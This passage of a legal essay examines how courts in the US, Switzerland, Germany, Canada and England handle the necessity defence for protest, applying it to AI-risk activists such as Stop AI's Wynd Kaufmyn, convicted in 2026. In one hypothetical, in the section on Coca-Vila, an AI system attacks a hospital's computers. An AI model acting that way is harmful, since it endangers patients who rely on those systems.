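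## How courts have treated the claim that there was no time

Activists who break the law because they believe time is short often have to justify that belief in court. They usually plead necessity, arguing that they broke a minor law to avoid a much greater harm and had no lawful alternative. The same defence would protect a hiker who broke into an empty cabin to escape a blizzard.

A verdict does not settle whether a protest was morally justified. A Montgomery court convicted Rosa Parks, and few people now think this showed she should have given up her seat. Judges also have to set rules that later defendants can use, whatever their cause. Acquittals are no better a guide. In 2018 a Minnesota judge acquitted three climate activists over an attempt to shut down an oil pipeline, but only because prosecutors had not proved the damage they alleged, and the activists never got to argue necessity.

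### Where the defence depends on time

Coca-Vila (2023), in *Punishing the Last Citizens?*, finds much the same four requirements in English-speaking and continental European legal systems. The defendant must have faced an imminent evil. The offence must have been a suitable way to avert it and must have done less harm than it prevented. The defendant must also have had no reasonable legal alternative.

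A protester against AI has little trouble showing that the harm she wants to prevent outweighs the harm she causes, since extinction is far worse than trespass. To argue that time was short, she must show both that the harm was imminent and that she had no legal alternative, and evidence for one can weaken her case for the other. Suppose she spends six months writing to legislators before she sits down in a doorway. The letters help to show that lawful means had failed, but a prosecutor can cite the six months as proof that the harm wasn't imminent. If she skips the letters, her situation looks more like an emergency, but the prosecutor can argue that she never tried a lawful alternative.

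Judges also have reason to be strict because necessity is a justification, so a defendant who succeeds with it did nothing legally wrong. As Coca-Vila explains, other people may then help with the same act or repeat it, and neither the police nor the people affected may stop them. If a court found that a protester was justified in chaining OpenAI's door, someone else could lawfully chain it the next morning.

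In American courts, the judge usually decides first whether the defendant has enough evidence for a jury to consider necessity. Many protesters lose at this stage, so no jury weighs their forecasts.

### *Schoon* and the Congress that can always change its mind

In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood on the counters and walls. Gregory Schoon and two others argued they had acted to prevent killings in El Salvador. The trial judge rejected the defence because the harm was not immediate, the protest would not stop it, and the protesters had lawful alternatives.

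On appeal, in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal Ninth Circuit went further and held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience. It reasoned in part that a sit-in at a tax office cannot stop a war by itself, because Congress would still have to change its policy, and that petitioning Congress is always a reasonable alternative, because Congress can change its policy at any time.

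Under that second reason, a short timeline doesn't matter, because the judges considered only whether Congress could act, not whether it could act soon enough. A protester who proved that an AI law would take four years to pass and the dangerous system two years to build would still lose. The rule excludes Brownlee's idea of relative futility, under which a lawful step can be useless because the crisis moves faster. The reasoning probably covers AI protesters even though they object to private companies rather than government spending, because Congress could stop the companies too.

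### Washington State lets a jury decide

State courts do not have to follow *Schoon*, and Washington's have taken a different view. In October 2016 Ken Ward, who had worked on environmental issues for about forty years, broke into a fenced site and closed a valve on a pipeline carrying Canadian tar sands oil. The trial judge barred him from arguing necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019) the state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because the jury should have heard the defence.

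Washington's courts ask whether the defendant reasonably believed the offence was necessary to avoid or reduce a greater harm, and whether he had a reasonable legal alternative. They do not usually list imminence as a separate element. The defendant can show that he had no such alternative by proving that he tried it, that he had no time to try it, or that a history of failed attempts shows it to be useless. Ward relied on his forty years of mostly unsuccessful campaigning, and the court thought a jury could accept this. He did not need to claim that he had no time, but an AI protester could make that claim under the same wording.

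The Washington Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2021 case from Spokane. George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railway tracks to block trains carrying coal and oil. A local judge agreed to let him argue necessity, but the county prosecutor persuaded higher courts to stop him, partly on the ground that citizens in a democracy always have lawful alternatives. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as true by definition and allowed Taylor to offer evidence that he had tried lawful means and that they had not worked.

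Both rulings held only that a jury should consider whether the men had acted out of necessity. An AI protester in Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, could perhaps put the November 2026 forecast before a jury. The prosecutor could cite the experts who expect AGI around 2050. The protester would also have to show a reasonable belief that her protest would reduce the danger. Ward had an advantage over most protesters on this point, because someone who closes a valve stops the oil for a few hours without having to persuade anyone.

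### Two European acquittals that did not last

Coca-Vila lists acquittals of climate protesters on grounds of necessity in the United States, Switzerland, France and Germany, and notes that higher courts had overturned most of them by 2023. The Swiss and German courts disagreed with the protesters about different elements of necessity.

In November 2018 activists staged a tennis match inside a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne to protest against the bank's fossil fuel investments and its sponsorship of Roger Federer. In January 2020 a judge acquitted twelve of them. He found that the climate danger was imminent and that the protest was a necessary and proportionate way to get the bank's attention. An appeal court convicted them that September, and the Swiss Federal Court largely upheld its decision in May 2021.

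The Federal Court rejected the defence mainly because it did not consider the danger imminent. It took an imminent danger to mean one that would materialise within hours of the offence. It also held that the Swiss necessity provision protects particular people's interests, such as life or property, and that the activists had acted for the general interest. Taken literally, a limit of hours would rule out the defence for every AI protester with a published forecast, even one who expected a catastrophe next month. The crew of the leaking ship would also lose the defence, because they have to turn back two days before the ship is in danger of sinking.

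German law is less strict about timing. Its criminal code requires a present danger that the defendant could not avert in any other way, but German courts can treat a long-lasting danger as present if averting it requires acting now. In November 2022 a judge in Flensburg used this provision to acquit an activist who had occupied a tree that developers wanted to cut down to build a hotel. The judge gave weight to the constitution's protection of the climate and to how little the state had done.

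The regional appeal court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal in August 2023 and sent the case back. It held that climate protection did not justify the trespass, since the activist had lawful ways to press for it. So even where a court accepts that a slow danger is already present, it may reject a protester's defence because lawful alternatives exist, without deciding how long those alternatives would take.

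### Canada and the evidence in *Breen*

Canadian law is also strict about time. In *R. v. Latimer* (2001) the Supreme Court of Canada held that the peril must be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur", not just foreseeable or likely. Few AI forecasters would claim virtual certainty about any date, so a defendant who quoted them accurately would help the prosecution show that the peril fails this test.

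Brownlee wrote her expert report for *R. v. Breen*, a British Columbia case. The court accepted only pages 3 to 8 as evidence. This excluded her section on last resort, which contains the argument about relative futility, so activists cannot cite the case as judicial support for that argument. A philosopher can help a court understand what civil disobedience is, but judges usually decide for themselves whether a defendant had a reasonable legal alternative.

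### A California ruling about poultry farms

The recent ruling that bears most directly on AI protesters is the California Court of Appeal's decision of 30 April 2026 in the case of Wayne Hsiung, who co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. Hsiung helped to organise mass trespasses at two Californian poultry farms in 2018 and 2019, and a jury convicted him of trespass and conspiracy.

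Under the judgment reproduced in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026), a jury may consider necessity only if there is evidence that the defendant broke the law to prevent a significant evil, had no adequate alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. There must also be evidence that she believed in good faith that the act was necessary, that this belief was objectively reasonable, and that she had not substantially contributed to the emergency. If the evidence on any of these points is too thin, the judge may keep the defence from the jury.

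Hsiung lost because the court saw no emergency. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the judges pointed out that the activists had prepared far ahead by taking legal advice, hiring a veterinarian to assess video footage, and training volunteers. Both trespasses also took place during or just before the group's annual conference. Hsiung and his colleagues had complained to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing, but the judges noted that Hsiung had not used a statute that lets private citizens seek official action against animal cruelty.

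On this reasoning, Stop AI harmed its legal case by announcing the date, time and place of its 2024 sit-in. Rawls wanted protesters to give such notice, but a California judge could treat it as proof that there was no emergency.

The inference from planning is weaker than the court made it sound. The crew of the leaking ship could spend a whole day planning a mutiny, and the danger would be just as real. People who have time to plan a protest may still not have time for a lawful remedy, because a protester can organise a sit-in much faster than Congress can pass a law. In *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer 2026), Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, makes the related argument that cruelty does not stop being an emergency because it is ongoing, and that an emergency exists when every lawful avenue has failed and the authorities refuse to act.

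The court still reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions, for a reason that could help protesters who were wrong about how little time was left. Some offences require a specific intent. Trespass under section 602(k) of California's Penal Code, for example, requires an intent to interfere with a lawful business. The court held that an honest but mistaken belief that necessity made the act legal could show that a defendant lacked this intent. Written opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor supported Hsiung's belief, and the trial judge should have let him put that defence to the jury. His conviction for refusing to leave the property stood, because that offence requires no specific intent.

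A protester whose forecast was wrong might therefore avoid conviction for one kind of trespass because she sincerely believed it. Roemer quotes the state attorney general's office complaining that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and warning that defendants could rely on their own moral codes. By July 2026 both sides had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case.

| Case | Protest | Time | Lawful alternatives | Result |
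|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schoon*, 1991 | Obstructed a tax office | Trial judge found no immediate harm | Congress can always change policy | Convictions upheld |
| *Ward*, 2019 | Closed a pipeline valve | No separate element | A jury could find that they had failed | Conviction reversed |
| Spokane, 2021 | Blocked trains | No separate element | Defendant may show that they had failed | Defence allowed |
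| Lausanne, 2020–21 | Played tennis in a bank | Danger not imminent | First judge found none that would work | Acquittal reversed |
| Flensburg, 2022–23 | Occupied a tree | First judge found a present danger | Appeal court found some | Acquittal overturned |
| *Hsiung*, 2026 | Entered poultry farms | Planning undermined the claim of emergency | A complaint under state law | Necessity rejected |

Juries sometimes acquit protesters anyway. On 25 November 2026 a jury cleared five climate activists of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters in London, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026). The verdict sets no precedent, and because English juries give no reasons, it does not show that the jurors accepted a claim that there was no time. They may have doubted that there was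 a conspiracy.

### Coca-Vila on who may decide

Coca-Vila would convict a climate protester even if she were right that no lawful step could work in time. He thinks most people misunderstand the purpose of the requirement that there be no legal alternative.

He rejects what he calls the moral understanding of necessity, on which citizens may set the law aside whenever doing so protects the greater interest. On that understanding, whether a legal alternative exists is a question of fact about whether any lawful route would have worked. Brownlee's house fire example and the calculation of what is lost by waiting both rely on this factual test.

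He replaces this with a question about jurisdiction. A democratic legislature has the authority to set climate policy, and officials have the authority to carry it out. Necessity allows a citizen to stand in for the state briefly when no official is available. A passer-by who takes a stranger's car to get a heart attack victim to hospital is doing what an ambulance crew would have done. A climate protester wants the state to adopt a different policy, and the people with the power to adopt it are available but have not done so. Their failure to act does not give her the authority to decide, however grave the harm.

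Coca-Vila's account would divide AI cases in an unusual way, by whether the authorities would want the act done. Suppose a night guard at a data centre has good evidence that an AI system is attacking a hospital's computers, and he cannot reach anyone in charge. If he breaks down a door to cut the power, he does what the police would want done, and the lack of time is a good reason for him to act. A protester who blocks the same door to demand a ban on AGI wants a law that Congress has not passed. On this account, it makes no difference whether she expects AGI in ten years or next month.

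Coca-Vila considers the objection that this view of democracy is old-fashioned, and that lawbreaking can make politics more democratic when an industry has captured the legislature. He calls the argument serious and gives several replies. Protesters can be right about the climate without representing what the majority wants. Companies lobby on nearly every subject, so lobbying alone doesn't show that a legislature has lost its authority. He thinks climate policy is more likely weak because most citizens prefer, perhaps irrationally, to put off the costs. Activists who want to make the public see the problem can hardly claim that the public already agrees with them.

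He also points out that indirect disobedience burdens bystanders. A driver stuck behind a blockade may reasonably ask why she should lose her freedom of movement so that someone else can spread a message.

The argument is strongest against judges who would rewrite policy through acquittals. It is weaker against letting a jury hear the defence, since Coca-Vila lists jury service among the lawful ways for citizens to take part in politics. Twelve jurors are a poor substitute for a national vote, but they are ordinary citizens, and Washington's courts sometimes let them decide whether the defendant had alternatives.

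Coca-Vila also assumes a reasonably well-functioning democracy, and admits that his argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that Western states qualify. AI raises a further difficulty, because a catastrophe might leave no parliament to correct its mistake. He could answer that irreversible harm makes it more important for the whole public to decide. That is fair while the legislature is deciding, but it gives the dissenter little comfort if the legislature never takes up the question.

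Coca-Vila's other argument would be a problem for AI protesters even if they rejected this one. He accepts that a single protest may count as part of a larger effort. A man who needs three fire extinguishers to put out a burning car is justified in taking the first, though it will not be enough alone. But that man controls all three steps, whereas a protester depends on other activists to follow her, then on the public, and then on politicians. The studies he cites mostly find that climate protest influences policy and does not put the public off, but he thinks the effect is too weak, indirect and unpredictable to meet the legal standard. Protests against AI are newer and smaller, so their effects are even harder to predict.

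### The case for lighter punishment

Coca-Vila wants courts to publicly condemn the offence by convicting these defendants, but to sentence them more mildly than ordinary criminals. He rejects Brownlee's proposal to excuse them altogether on grounds of conscience, because civil disobedients are trying to change policy and not merely to avoid doing wrong themselves.

He gives three reasons for reducing the punishment. People who protest openly usually accept responsibility for what they did, which is already a mitigating factor in most criminal codes. Harsh sentences for acts close to lawful protest can deter others from exercising their rights. And someone who damages property to make a political point is not rejecting property as an institution, so her offence carries a different message from a thief's. He expects fines, community service or suspended sentences. He would not reduce the punishment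 for a protest that deliberately attacks people's physical safety or freedom of movement, such as a kidnapping, even if the cause was good.

The third reason brings back some of what he wanted to keep out of court. It applies when the defendant seeks a policy change that "can be considered reasonable", so a judge who may not assess climate policy when deciding guilt has to assess it, at least roughly, when passing sentence. The stakes are lower in sentencing because a generous judge shortens the sentence without making the blockade legal.

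English judges have long followed a similar practice. In *R. v. Jones* (2006), a case about protests at military bases before the Iraq war, Lord Hoffmann described an understanding in which protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, and courts take their conscientious motives into account. That leniency has limits, and in 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Roger Hallam's sentence for conspiring to block the M25 motorway only from five years to four.

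### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn joined the Stop AI blockade of OpenAI's headquarters. She had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years, and police had arrested her before over causes such as nuclear disarmament. KQED reported that Guido Reichstadter told the crowd they had a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives" before he put a steel chain through the door handles. Officers offered to let the protesters use the pavement, but they refused, and someone cut the chain.

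The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. That reduced the risk to anyone inside but made it hard to argue that the protesters had prevented any harm, because few people would have been developing AI there that day. They could more plausibly claim to have drawn attention to the danger of AI, which *Schoon* treats as indirect.

Kaufmyn later spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" at a press conference in November 2025. That is far too long to count as imminent on the Swiss court's view, yet even three years might be too short for Congress to act. On her estimate, the moral argument from urgency has some force, but the legal defence has almost none.

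Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner did not dispute that they had obstructed OpenAI. They wanted a trial to publicise the danger, and Stop AI said it would be the first time in history that ordinary jurors considered the threat of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge left the trial judge to decide whether the subpoena was valid, but a court quashed it in December. Gazetteer SF reported that when Kaufmyn came to court in 2026, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and the defence hoped to reissue the subpoena if the judge allowed it.

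Altman never had to testify, but Stuart Russell testified for the defence. IBTimes UK reports his view that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable AI. An expert like Russell can help prove that the danger is serious, but he has less to offer on whether chaining a door would reduce it or whether Kaufmyn could have protested on the pavement instead.

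The jury convicted her in June 2026 on four misdemeanour counts. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* lists them as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Mishaan said the judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". That was probably the first count listed, which would leave three convictions.

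It is unclear whether the judge formally instructed the jury on necessity. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that David Krueger, the AI researcher who supported Kaufmyn, said the jury had rejected her necessity defence, and IBTimes UK gives a similar account. Both imply that the jurors considered the argument, but neither describes the judge's instructions, and the District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity. Russell's testimony doesn't show that the jury received the instruction, because after *Hsiung* a judge could have admitted it as evidence of what Kaufmyn honestly believed. The jury probably heard the argument in some form. Even if it received the full instruction, a guilty verdict doesn't reveal which element of the defence failed, since the jurors may have accepted the claims about extinction and still thought she should have moved to the pavement.

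*Hsiung* may also matter to her trespass conviction, since the jury found her guilty under section 602(k), among other provisions. The Court of Appeal had decided *Hsiung* only weeks earlier. She would have an argument on appeal if the judge kept the jury from considering whether she honestly thought necessity made the blockade legal. However, she would need evidence of a good-faith belief about the law, not only about AI. Reichstadter's speech at the door is some evidence that the group held such a belief, but it is much weaker than the written legal opinions Hsiung had.

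Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve seven because each day in custody counted as two. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF. She began her jail term on 14 August. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order, but press reports of the sentence and jailing mention no appeal against the conviction.

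The sentence was lenient compared with the legal maximum of a year, and she had herself guessed she would get about 30 days. It was still harsher than Coca-Vila generally recommends, because he would normally avoid jail for a minor, non-violent offence.

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Before her trial, a judge had issued a warrant for her co-defendant Kirchner when he missed a hearing in November 2025, and police had arrested another co-defendant, Reichstadter, in December for allegedly returning to OpenAI in breach of a court order. If the 13 students arrested in the Washington occupation that Wilkins reported went to trial, they would probably argue that lawful channels were blocked rather than that a deadline was near. On Coca-Vila's view, a court should reject that argument too, unless the industry had so much influence that Congress no longer had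 a rightful claim to decide.
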